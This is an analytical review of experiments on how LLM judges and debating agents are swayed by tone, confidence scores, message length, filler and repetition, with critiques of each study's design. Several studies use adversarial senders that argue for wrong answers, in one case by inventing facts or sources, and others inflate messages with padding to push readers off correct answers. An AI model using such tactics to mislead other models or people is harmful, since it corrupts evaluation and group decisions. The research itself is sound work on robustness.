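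EMBER has two parts. In the first, which has 2,000 instances, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. In the second, which has 823, the judge sees an instruction with one correct and one incorrect response and has to pick the correct one. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The table gives results for correct answers written by GPT-4 in the first part, and for pairs with a plainly worded incorrect response in the second.

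| Judge | Correct answer accepted: plain | Certain | Doubtful | Correct response chosen: plain | Certain | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
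| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

In the pairwise comparison, all five judges chose the correct response most often when it was plain, less often when it was certain and least often when it was doubtful. Zhou and colleagues found the same order when a reward model scored plain, certain and doubtful openings. These judges favor assured answers over hedged ones mainly because they mark down hedging.

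Phrases expressing doubt also made judges reject more wrong answers. Without them, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers and 53.2% of its incorrect ones. With them, it accepted 47.8% of the correct answers and 12.8% of the incorrect ones. The gap between the two rates narrowed from about 42 points to 35, so the phrases mostly made the judge stricter and did not help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

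In the first part, a judge is usually wrong to penalise doubt, because it has the reference answer and only needs to compare. Some cases are borderline. For example, a strict grader might treat a reply that opens with the inserted phrase "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal. In the second part, the judge has no reference and must rely partly on its own knowledge. Hedged answers are more often wrong in ordinary model output, and a judge that had learned this would have some reason to mark them down. But the benchmark adds hedges regardless of correctness, so the added hedges are not evidence that an answer is wrong.

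The wording did not affect human graders on the first task. In a sample of 100 instances for each version, they were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and certain answers and 87.0% on doubtful ones. The effect on models could be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added doubt phrases to GPT-4o's responses.

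The five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the problem may be different in current models. The paper reports that stronger models changed their verdicts less often, but GPT-4o's drop from 92.7% to 73.7% in the first part is a serious exception, so the problem may not disappear as models become more capable.

### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

EMBER adds a phrase to a finished answer. A sender trying to sound convincing can also choose its examples, leave out awkward facts and appeal to emotion. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the correct answer to a question neutrally, while a second copy defended a false answer forcefully, with emotional language and no hint of doubt. A third copy, the judge, read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1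 to 5. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

For example, the false answer to whether sharks get cancer reads "Absolutely not" and then mentions their "unique immune system". A judge that accepts this answer might be responding to the certain tone or to the reason given.

The basic measure is the persuasion override rate (POR), the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also propose a confidence-weighted version, CW-POR:

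CW-POR = (sum of c over questions where the judge picks the false answer) ÷ (sum of c over all questions).

Here c is the judge's confidence in its decision on a question. It is the judge's stated rating, scaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the larger of the two probabilities the model assigns to the final verdicts "Answer A" and "Answer B". This larger probability is always between 0.5 and 1. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give c = 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

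Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 30 of 100 questions. If its confidence averages 0.6 on those and 0.8 on the rest, CW-POR is 18 ÷ (18 + 56), or about 24%. If the averages are swapped, CW-POR is 24 ÷ (24 + 42), or about 36%. It exceeds 30% when the judge is, on average, more confident in its mistakes than in its correct choices.

CW-POR measures only relative confidence, although Agarwal and Khanna present it as a measure of how strongly a judge believes the falsehood. In the example, a judge with a confidence of 0.9 on every question would score 30%, and so would a judge with a confidence of 0.5. Another problem is that c uses the larger of the two probabilities, so it can count strong internal support for Answer A as confidence in a written verdict for Answer B.

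The word limit for both senders ran from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. Most of the models had their lowest CW-POR at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, Mistral 7B's rate climbed again, Phi-4 14B's stayed comparatively low and steady, and the rates of the small Llama model and Granite 3.2 8B rose gently towards 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little information for the judge, while long ones give the false side room for rhetoric. Their design can't test this, because the limit applied to the true and the false answer at once, and a longer true answer could also have helped or confused the judge. The two answers may also have differed in length, since the limit was only a maximum.

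The judges were usually less confident, on both measures, when they picked the false answer. Phi-4's stated ratings, however, stayed fairly high even when it was wrong. More surprisingly, most of the models had a higher CW-POR on TruthfulQA's non-adversarial questions than on those its creators designed to be tricky.

These results don't show whether a forceful tone persuades, because the forceful answer was always false and the neutral answer always true. If a judge picks the false answer 30% of the time, the tone may have persuaded it on some questions, or the judge may have already believed the misconception, which is quite likely with this benchmark. The tone may even have made the false answer less convincing, as EMBER's results for certainty would suggest.

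Separating the effect of forcefulness from that of correctness takes two more runs on the same questions, one with a neutral defender of the false answer and one with a forceful defender of the true answer. Suppose that, against the same neutral true answer, the false answer won 30% of the time when forceful and 22% when neutral. Forcefulness would then have raised its win rate by 8 percentage points. If forcefulness helped the true answer by the same amount, the judge would be responding to style regardless of correctness. Even then, the measured effect would include any changes in what the sender chose to argue or leave out, unless the experimenter also held the reasons fixed.

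### Which words go with a flip

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested arguments without explicit disagreement. They had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question. If it answered correctly, it was then shown the argument, after a fixed opening with the words "this reasoning supports another choice as correct". The test covered seven models and used questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

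Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, Llama-3.3-70B 75.8%, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. On average, a one-sentence argument had nearly the same effect as a ten-sentence one. When the prompt said that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, the abandonment rate rose by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B, although the argument was the same.

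In another set of runs, the models read ten-sentence arguments written by other models. The reader's identity explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the writer's identity explained 12.0%. That 12.0% includes differences in the quality of the writers' reasons and, presumably, in their tone, so ordinary differences in style probably account for at most a modest part of the variation. But all the writers had the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of deliberately sounding more certain.

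Nikeghbal and colleagues also report surface features of language that correlate with whether a model held or flipped its answer. These correlations don't establish causation, because the experiment varied the argument's length, attribution and writer, but not the tone of an otherwise identical argument. If assured words were more common where models flipped, the words might have caused the flips. Alternatively, some wrong options may be easier to defend, which would make the writer sound surer and the reader more likely to give in.

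### What a clean test of tone requires

A clean test would take a model that has already given an answer and show it the same argument in certain, doubtful and plain wording. If "definitely" beats "perhaps" by 10 points, the plain version can show whether certainty helped or doubt hurt, and EMBER's results suggest that this distinction matters. The sender should argue for both true and false answers, so that researchers don't mistake a general tendency to agree for a specific tendency to accept confident errors. They should also check that each version gives the same reasons, since even a small edit can turn a tentative argument into a conclusive one.

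EMBER meets most of these conditions, but its readers are judges grading other models' answers, so they have no earlier answer of their own to give up. In the first part, they also have the reference answer. Hao and colleagues showed the reader a previous answer, but they compared only a bare answer with a claim that it was correct, and the peer was always wrong. None of the experiments described here combines EMBER's matched wording with a reader that has already committed to an answer.

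The two designs would be easy to combine. A reader would answer a question and then see another model's answer in one of EMBER's three versions, with the reasons unchanged. The main difficulty is that the study would need many questions. Hao and colleagues' comparison for GPT-4o used 500 cases from 100 questions, and its confidence interval was still about 12 points wide, so it could easily have missed a tone effect of 5 points. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many questions.

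## Stated confidence scores

The effect of a stated confidence score seems easier to test than the effect of tone, because an experimenter can change "60" to "95" at the end of a message without altering the argument. Developers have also built scores into debate systems so that models can follow the peers most likely to be right. This works only if the scores track correctness and the models reading them give them the right weight.

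### From an answer to a score in a prompt

The simplest way to get a score is to ask for one. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, present a debate system called ConfMAD, in which each model ends its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Their other method uses the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model assigned to the n tokens of its final answer:

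score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the score is the square root of that, 0.6. Without the root, long answers would score lower just because they are long.

Raw scores track correctness poorly, so Lin and Hooi add a calibration step. Before the debates, they collect the models' answers and scores on a separate set of questions and fit a curve that converts a raw score into an estimated chance of being right. One of their methods, Platt scaling, uses the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−(A·s + B))), where s is the raw score and A and B are fitted to the data. If a model's answers scored at 95 are right only 60% of the time, the curve should convert a 95 into a chance near 60%.

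The software then adds the model's reasons, answer and calibrated score to the debate history. The next model receives this history with the question and replies in the same format, and the software adds that reply to the history too. The score is only a few more tokens in the next model's prompt, and the model can ignore them.

### Do readers respond to the number?

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The first speaker gave its reasons, its answer and a confidence score between 0.0 and 1.0. The second read them, looked for flaws, and gave its own answer and score. If they disagreed, each could reply once more. The prompt required a score but gave no instructions for weighing the opponent's.

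Both models were more likely to switch when their opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert acknowledge that the models may have been responding to better arguments rather than to the score, and they ran no debates without scores for comparison. Question difficulty is another possible cause, because both models were more confident on the easier types of question, where the opponent's argument was probably also easier to follow.

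In one of the published debates, Qwen3 answered "no" with a confidence of 1.0, DeepSeek answered "yes" at 0.9, Qwen3 repeated its "no" at 1.0, and DeepSeek conceded. In its last message, DeepSeek adopted Qwen3's distinction between the method that is correct in principle and the one that is feasible, and didn't mention the score. A gap of 0.1 would have been weak evidence, because the prompt told both models to be confident and neither reported a confidence below 0.6. In 577 debates, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.9, and the models still corrected it during the debate.

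Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, recorded the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to each answer option, then told it something like "Agent A thinks the answer is B" and asked again. They conclude that models conform most when they are unsure of their own answer and perceive their peer as confident. The peers never stated their confidence, and "perceived confidence" here means the probability GPT-4o-mini had given the peer's answer before it was told that answer.

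Across six benchmarks, the reader changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer chose the reader's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer chose the option the reader rated least likely. The reader's confidence in its own answer also limits its confidence in the peer's, because the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. A reader that gives its own answer 90% can give the peer's at most 10%. The gap between these two probabilities therefore measures how close the reader already was to switching. It predicts switching well, but it isn't evidence about how readers treat a sender's score.

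In the same paper, describing the peer as an expert in the question's field, rather than in another field, raised the flip rate from 48% to 55%, so readers do respond to information about a sender's likely accuracy. In another experiment, with several peers, Cho and colleagues gave the reader either the percentage of agents behind each answer or a list of each agent's answer. On factual questions, the correlation between switching and the balance of agreement was stronger with percentages (−0.37) than with the list (−0.14). Readers can evidently use a number in a prompt, at least when it summarises votes.

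### What an ideal reader would do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone speaks. If a calibrated agent answers A with confidence p, the odds in favour of A become p to 1 − p. If a second agent is independent, meaning that its mistakes are no more likely when the first agent is wrong, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the second agent's own. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A reader can therefore add up

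log(p / (1 − p))

for all the agents that answer A, do the same for B, and choose the answer with the larger total.

Suppose two agents answer A at 60% and one answers B at 95%. With natural logarithms, each of the first two contributes log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 0.81 together. The third contributes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. B wins with a probability of about 89%.

If the third agent is instead right only 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, its vote is worth 0.405. A then wins by 0.81 to 0.405, and the probability of A is 60%. A majority vote, which ignores the scores, would have chosen A in both cases. Following the scores is better than a majority vote here only if the third agent's true accuracy is above about 69%, where its odds of being right equal the combined odds of the other two.

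Independent evidence is just as important. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applies the same formula to two debating agents, but multiplies the total by a discount fitted to data. The discount should be close to 1 if the agents' evidence is independent and their scores are calibrated. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For two agents that agree at 80% confidence each, the formula gives a combined confidence of 94% without the discount and about 86% with the median discount.

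Dependence among only some of the agents can change which answer wins, though a single discount on all the evidence can't. Two independent agents at 75% confidence outweigh one at 85%, by 2.20 to 1.73 in log-odds. If the two are copies that always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence, and the agent at 85% wins by 1.73 to 1.10. Many debates use several copies of one model, so a reader that adds up their scores as if they were independent can be misled even when every score is calibrated.

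### Perfect scores in front of imperfect readers

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the quality of the scores from how the reader uses them. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds, then decided the answer by majority vote. Yoffe and colleagues calculated each copy's uncertainty from the entropy of its token probabilities, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

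Yoffe and colleagues passed this information on in two ways. First, they wrote a confidence score from 1 to 10 in the prompt for each agent, scaled so that the three scores averaged about 5. Three agents that are all guessing therefore get much the same scores as three that are all sure. A model reading these scores can tell which agent is surer, but not how sure it is, which the model would need to know to apply the log-odds rule. Second, they changed the reading model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They increased the weights on messages from confident agents and reduced them on messages from uncertain ones.

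They also tested perfect scores, giving every right answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 in the prompt. A real system could not assign these scores because doing so requires the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | No scores | Entropy score in prompt | Entropy score through attention | Perfect score in prompt | Perfect score through attention |
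|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 54% | 55% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 63% | 64% | 67% | 72% |

The realistic scores barely improved accuracy, and the differences of a point or so are within the margin of error. This is partly because the scores were poor. A right answer had lower uncertainty than a wrong one in only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But even perfect scores raised accuracy by only 4 points over no scores, although a model that followed them would have ended on the right answer whenever any of the three agents had it. So these models' failure to use the scores well was at least as much of a problem as the scores' quality.

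With perfect scores, the attention method multiplied the weights on wrong answers by 0.00001, which nearly deletes them and leaves the model little to judge. Its much larger gains therefore don't show that the models had learned to interpret confidence. Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so stronger models may do better with a number in the prompt.

### Calibrated scores

Lin and Hooi report larger gains from including confidence scores in the prompt. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 on two mathematics benchmarks, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and the reasoning benchmark Big-Bench Hard. The two models answered independently, then debated in turns for two rounds. Debate with self-reported scores, adjusted by Platt scaling, was 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the same debate without scores.

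Some of that gain may come from how the system chose its final answer, not from the scores' effect on the models that read them. When the two models still disagreed at the end, the system with scores took the more confident model's answer, while the system without scores used a majority vote, which with two models meant choosing at random. Lin and Hooi don't compare ConfMAD with a vote among independent answers. The accuracy of each model's own final answer is better evidence of the scores' effect on readers. It rose in all 16 combinations of debater, partner and benchmark, by 1.0 to 6.4 points and by about 3.3 on average.

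This suggests that the models used the scores. Alternatively, having to state a confidence score may have made them more careful with their own answers. A control in which the models state scores but never see each other's would distinguish between the two explanations.

The quality of the scores also mattered. Lin and Hooi tried histogram binning, which groups raw scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its range. When applied to the same kind of self-reported scores, Platt scaling gave higher system accuracy than binning in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.5 points. These figures measure the whole system, so better scores may have helped the readers, the final choice between the two answers, or both. Even with good scores, debate was not always worthwhile. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time, more often than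 in any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini.

Elahi and colleagues tested ConfMAD on five benchmarks, with six pairs of open models on each, and did not reproduce its advantage. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for the balance between classes) was within 1 point of plain debate's on every benchmark, whether the confidence scores were self-reported or came from token probabilities. A two-agent version of DebUnc did worse than plain debate on all five. Unlike in the original studies, each pair had only one exchange, and three of the benchmarks asked about stances or hate speech, where the correct label is often debatable. But ConfMAD had no clear advantage on MMLU either. ConfMAD's original gain may depend on the models or on the longer debate, so it should not be taken as typical.

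Elahi and colleagues propose methods that do the log-odds arithmetic in software, without involving the readers. With these methods, the system's final confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its answers weren't consistently more accurate than the best single model's.

### Training models to state and use scores

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a theoretical argument for why scores should help. In its model of debate, each agent keeps a tally for every option and adds one to the matching tally for each answer it reads. If identical agents give the right answer 60% of the time, the right answer receives 60% of the additions on average, and the expected belief in it stays at 60% however long they debate. Suppose instead that each addition is weighted by stated confidence, and that right answers come with an average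 score of 8 and wrong ones with 6. The right answer then gains 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 per message on average, and the wrong ones gain 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. About two thirds of the new weight goes to the right answer, so belief in it tends to rise.

The proof assumes that models weight answers by their scores, which the models in DebUnc barely did when the scores were in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train models both to give accurate scores and to use the scores they read. Each agent gives a score from 0 to 10, which the training converts to a probability w, so a 9 becomes 0.9. Apart from scaling, the reward for the score is log(w) if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. For a score of 9, the reward is −0.11 if the answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. On average, a model gets the highest reward by reporting its true chance of being right. It also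 gets a reward for giving the right answer after reading the others' answers and scores, which should teach it to use them.

They tested five copies of a model over five rounds and compared the results with plain debate and with a majority vote on independent first answers. They also tried starting the debate with more diverse answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most. In another version, they trained the model to settle on the best answer but left out the reward for calibrated scores. The table shows average accuracy, weighting each of the six benchmarks equally.

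| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start, no training | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Diverse start, training with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate after confidence training beats plain debate by 4 to 5 points, but plain debate is a weak baseline because it does worse than not debating. The advantage over a majority vote is just over 1 point for Qwen and about 2.5 for Llama. Some of that advantage may come from extra practice. Zhu and colleagues trained the debating models on the question sets that supply four of the six benchmarks, while the models in the majority vote had no such training.

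Comparing the last two rows better isolates the effect of the confidence reward, because both versions had training and a diverse start. The reward adds about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions not used in training, both versions do better than the majority vote, but the reward adds less than 1 point for either model. Most of the improvement on GPQA therefore seems to come from the other changes.

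Even this comparison can't show whether the 1 to 2 points come from the model writing better scores or from it reading the messages better, because the same trained model does both. Giving the trained model's messages to an untrained model would test the scores alone. Shuffling the scores among the messages before the trained model reads them would show how much it relies on the scores.

### A past record instead of a self-report

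A score doesn't have to come from the model it describes. In Jin, Ma and colleagues' *Remember and Reweight* (2026), the software stores past debates and records which agents turned out to be right. When a new debate begins, it retrieves similar situations for each reader and estimates how reliable each peer is:

reliability = (sum of similarities for cases where the peer was right) ÷ (sum of all similarities).

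Similarity measures how closely the peer's current response resembles its response in a past case. If the software retrieves three cases with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third, the peer's reliability is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.70. The software marks the peer's message as high confidence if the reliability is above 0.55 and as low confidence if it is below 0.45. Otherwise, it leaves the message unmarked.

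This would correct the earlier example of the agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time. If the records of that agent and the two agents supporting A all showed about 60% accuracy, all three messages would carry the same label, and A would have two supporters against one. But the labels are crude. An agent with an estimated reliability of 56% gets the same label as one with 99%, though the log-odds rule would give the second about 19 times as much weight.

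The estimates may also be too high. When agents disagree, the software favours past debates in which the reader ended up with the right answer, and its peers were probably right more often than usual in those debates. The method also needs feedback on whether past answers were correct, which Jin and colleagues take from the benchmarks' answer keys. They suggest that a verifier model or the result of running a program could provide that feedback in other settings.

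Jin and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing debate methods on mathematics, economics, engineering and TruthfulQA. Their ablations indicate that both the retrieved cases and the confidence labels contribute. The retrieved cases can change what the reader believes about the question before it considers its peers' answers, so the full gain can't be credited to better scores. The labels are only text in the prompt, so their effect depends on how much weight the reader gives them.

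## Length and repetition

A confidence score adds only a few tokens to a message, but a sender can add hundreds by writing a longer argument, repeating its conclusion or adding meaningless text. If readers accept longer messages more often, the cause could be the extra reasons or just the extra text.

### Sending the thinking text

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply. Zhao and colleagues tested passing these replies to another model with and without the thinking. Seven models tried to persuade one another in pairs, using four-option MMLU questions that the model being persuaded had first answered correctly. The experimenters always put the correct answer at A, and the persuading model always argued for D.

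Including the thinking text raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 percentage points. This text makes a message longer but also gives the reader more reasons, so the average doesn't separate the effects of length and content. The same problem affects another of the researchers' experiments, in which they varied the token limit for the sender's message, because a sender with more room can also make more points. Longer messages usually persuaded more often, especially on factual questions, though not with every increase in the limit.

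### Replacing the thinking with filler

To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking text with other text. They used one pair of models, Hunyuan-7B as the sender and Qwen2.5-7B as the reader. The original thinking averaged 362 tokens.

| Text sent with the reply | Matched to the original length? | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 46.3% |
| Original thinking | (original) | 65.8% |
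| Padding tokens | Yes | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | Yes | 61.6% |
| A conclusion sentence, repeated | Yes | 70.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash's thinking on the same question | No | 32.4% |

Padding tokens are meaningless blanks that software uses to make texts equally long. Adding them raised the persuasion rate by 16.0 points, about four fifths of the 19.5 points that the original thinking added. The padding was as long as the original thinking, so only the remaining 3.5 points can be attributed to content. The repeated conclusion was more persuasive than the original thinking.

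The 3.5 points are not a good estimate of what sound reasoning would add, because the sender was defending a wrong answer and had few sound reasons to give. Thinking text is also closer to working notes than to a finished argument, and may include doubts about the answer the sender has to defend.

The padding may also have made Qwen more likely to change its answer without making the message more convincing, much as neutral lines led Hu and Qu's models to drop some correct answers. A run with 362 padding tokens and no sender would show how often Qwen moves to D because of the padding alone.

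That control matters more because the target was always D. Models can favour certain option letters regardless of what the options contain, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed positions introduce this bias. If Qwen tends to pick D when its prompt is confusing, filler would raise the persuasion rate even if Qwen wasn't persuaded. When they reversed the positions, the persuasion rates changed, but the pattern of which models persuade or give in more often stayed the same. This doesn't establish that the gains from filler would remain with the positions reversed. Randomizing the positions in the substitution experiment would settle whether the gains depend on position.

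### How much length, and how many repetitions

In further runs, Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of tokens in each kind of filler. The table shows the persuasion rates for four of the six lengths tested.

| Filler | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding tokens | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

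Every kind of filler became more persuasive as it got longer, which is the paper's best evidence that length has an effect of its own. The type of filler also mattered, even when the text was meaningless. Twenty padding tokens added less than a point to the 46.3% for the reply alone, while twenty random tokens added more than 8 points. Perhaps random tokens are more disruptive because they look like content the reader should understand.

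They then tested repetition separately. They fixed the total length at 362 tokens, inserted the conclusion sentence one to ten times, and filled the rest with padding. They also varied whether the sentences came at the start, middle or end. With a single insertion, the persuasion rate was 73% to 74%, depending on position. It stayed between 72.4% and 74.9% across all combinations of count and position, and ten insertions did no better than one.

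Zhao and colleagues conclude that length and repetition both cause persuasion. Their results support a narrower claim about repetition. The sender's reply already argues for D, so the first inserted sentence restates its conclusion, and this raised the rate by about 11 points over padding alone. Saying it nine more times added nothing. The effects of length and restatement also overlap somewhat. Compared with the reply alone, 362 tokens of padding added 16 points, as did 20 tokens of the conclusion. Padding and one conclusion sentence together added about 27, which is less than the sum of the two. (Their analysis of the reader's attention, which was concentrated on conclusion sentences, fits the large effect of a single one.)

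Repetition may matter more for other models. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) looked for this effect by having models interact with a simulated social media feed and then rate claims. The effect differed between models, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Fastowski and Kasneci, in which repeated false information quickly changed Llama-2-13B's accuracy, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were resilient. One small Qwen model's response to repetition is therefore a poor guide to how other models will respond.

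### When longer text is less persuasive

When Gemini's thinking replaced Hunyuan's, the persuasion rate fell to 32.4%, almost 14 points below the rate with no thinking text. Zhao and colleagues didn't match the two texts for length. If Gemini's was shorter, that could explain why it was less persuasive than Hunyuan's. But a short text should not do worse than no text at all, so something in the content of Gemini's must have made the reader less likely to choose D.

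They take this as a sign that flawed or contradictory reasoning reduces persuasion. But Gemini's reasoning may instead have been good enough to give the reader a hint about the correct answer. A capable model that has to defend a wrong answer may well mention the correct one in its thinking, or note that the answer it has to defend looks wrong. Another of their results fits this explanation: turning on Gemini's thinking lowered its persuasion rate by an average of 8.7 points even when the reader saw only the reply. They suggest that thinking may have introduced conflicting content into the message. An easy way to check would be to count how many of Gemini's texts name the correct answer.

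The reader did not always accept the reply that came with the most text. Whether the extra text was Hunyuan's notes or blanks made little difference, but its content had a large effect when it probably contradicted the reply.

### One long argument among five peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested length with real arguments and several senders. A reader received a question along with five peers' answers and reasons, in random order, and gave a final answer. Four peers tried to answer correctly and gave one-sentence reasons. The fifth, the adversary, had to argue persuasively for a particular wrong option and was allowed to invent facts or sources. Its argument ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. Because the reader did not answer alone first, the study measured its accuracy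 rather than its switch rate.

Each run used six copies of Qwen2.5, with either 7 or 14 billion parameters. In the 14B version, the adversary's argument typically grew from about 50 words to about 260. The table shows the reader's accuracy with a one-sentence argument and how many percentage points it fell when the argument grew to three paragraphs.

| Task | 7B: accuracy, one sentence | 7B: loss | 14B: accuracy, one sentence | 14B: loss |
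|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, ambiguous | 97.9% | 4.0 | 99.4% | 0.2 |
| BBQ race, ambiguous | 94.0% | 3.6 | 96.3% | 0.0 |
| BBQ gender, clear | 77.2% | 3.2 | 81.4% | 9.5 |
| BBQ race, clear | 85.8% | 3.1 | 91.4% | 10.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and technology | 35.5% | 2.0 | 42.8% | 0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, social science | 55.5% | 1.0 | 66.5% | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, humanities | 38.0% | 2.7 | 45.0% | 0.3 |
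| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 35.0% | 1.7 | 43.0% | 1.7 |
| MetaTool, is a tool needed? | 57.8% | 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.5 |
| MetaTool, which tool? | 73.8% | 1.2 | 69.3% | 1.1 |

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, with short scenes about two people and questions about them. The clear version of a scene gives enough information to answer the question, while in the ambiguous version the right answer is that nobody can tell. MetaTool tests whether a model can recognize when a request calls for an external tool, such as a piece of software, and choose one that fits.

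Ko and colleagues report that longer arguments consistently lowered accuracy on most tasks. The direction is consistent, but many of the losses are tiny. The 14B reader lost 0.3 points on science and technology, or two questions out of 600, and length barely affected its accuracy on the ambiguous BBQ questions. The only large losses are the 14B reader's on the clear BBQ questions, where the text of the scene contained the answer. Accuracy there fell steadily, except that it barely changed between five sentences and one paragraph. The adversary's paragraphs were slightly shorter than its five-sentence arguments, so this exception is to be expected if length lowers accuracy.

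Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable to long-winded misinformation in clear cases. Their comparison can't establish this, because the larger model was tested against a copy of itself. That copy wrote longer arguments than the 7B adversary (about 250 words against about 175 on these questions) and probably better ones. Giving both models the same arguments would test whether the larger one is easier to mislead.

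They also say that one verbose peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries. For the 7B reader on the clear BBQ questions, this is about right. Accuracy on the gender questions was 74.0% with one three-paragraph adversary and 73.7% with two one-sentence adversaries. For the 14B reader, accuracy was 71.9% and 65.1%, so the long argument lowered it a little over half as much as a second adversary did. Part of the second adversary's effect comes from having one fewer honest peer.

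### Reasoning about other problems

A debate fills a model's prompt with text, which might harm its answers even if the text is irrelevant to the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by comparing their debates with a control. In the debates, each of the ten copies of a model read the other nine's answers and reasons before revising its own. In the control, each copy instead read what peers had written about unrelated problems. The table shows how often the team's vote was right after the last round.

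| Model and task | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

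The difference between the last two columns estimates the effect of extra text that makes no claim about the question. It is 4 points or less in five of the six rows, so extra text alone usually didn't disrupt the models much. The exception is Ministral on arithmetic, which lost 17 points when the text discussed other problems and almost 11 more when the text discussed the problem being asked.

Unrelated text also didn't pull the models towards a particular answer. In debates on the multiple-choice questions, between 70% and 86% of the copies, depending on the model, ended on the most common answer among their peers. In the control, 24% to 25% did, about what chance would produce with four options. The padding in Zhao and colleagues' experiment came with a reply that argued for D, so the two results are compatible if extra text can strengthen a claim but can't replace one. The results could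 also differ because the revision prompt in the debates reminded the copies of their own previous answers, a reminder Qwen did not get in the padding experiment.

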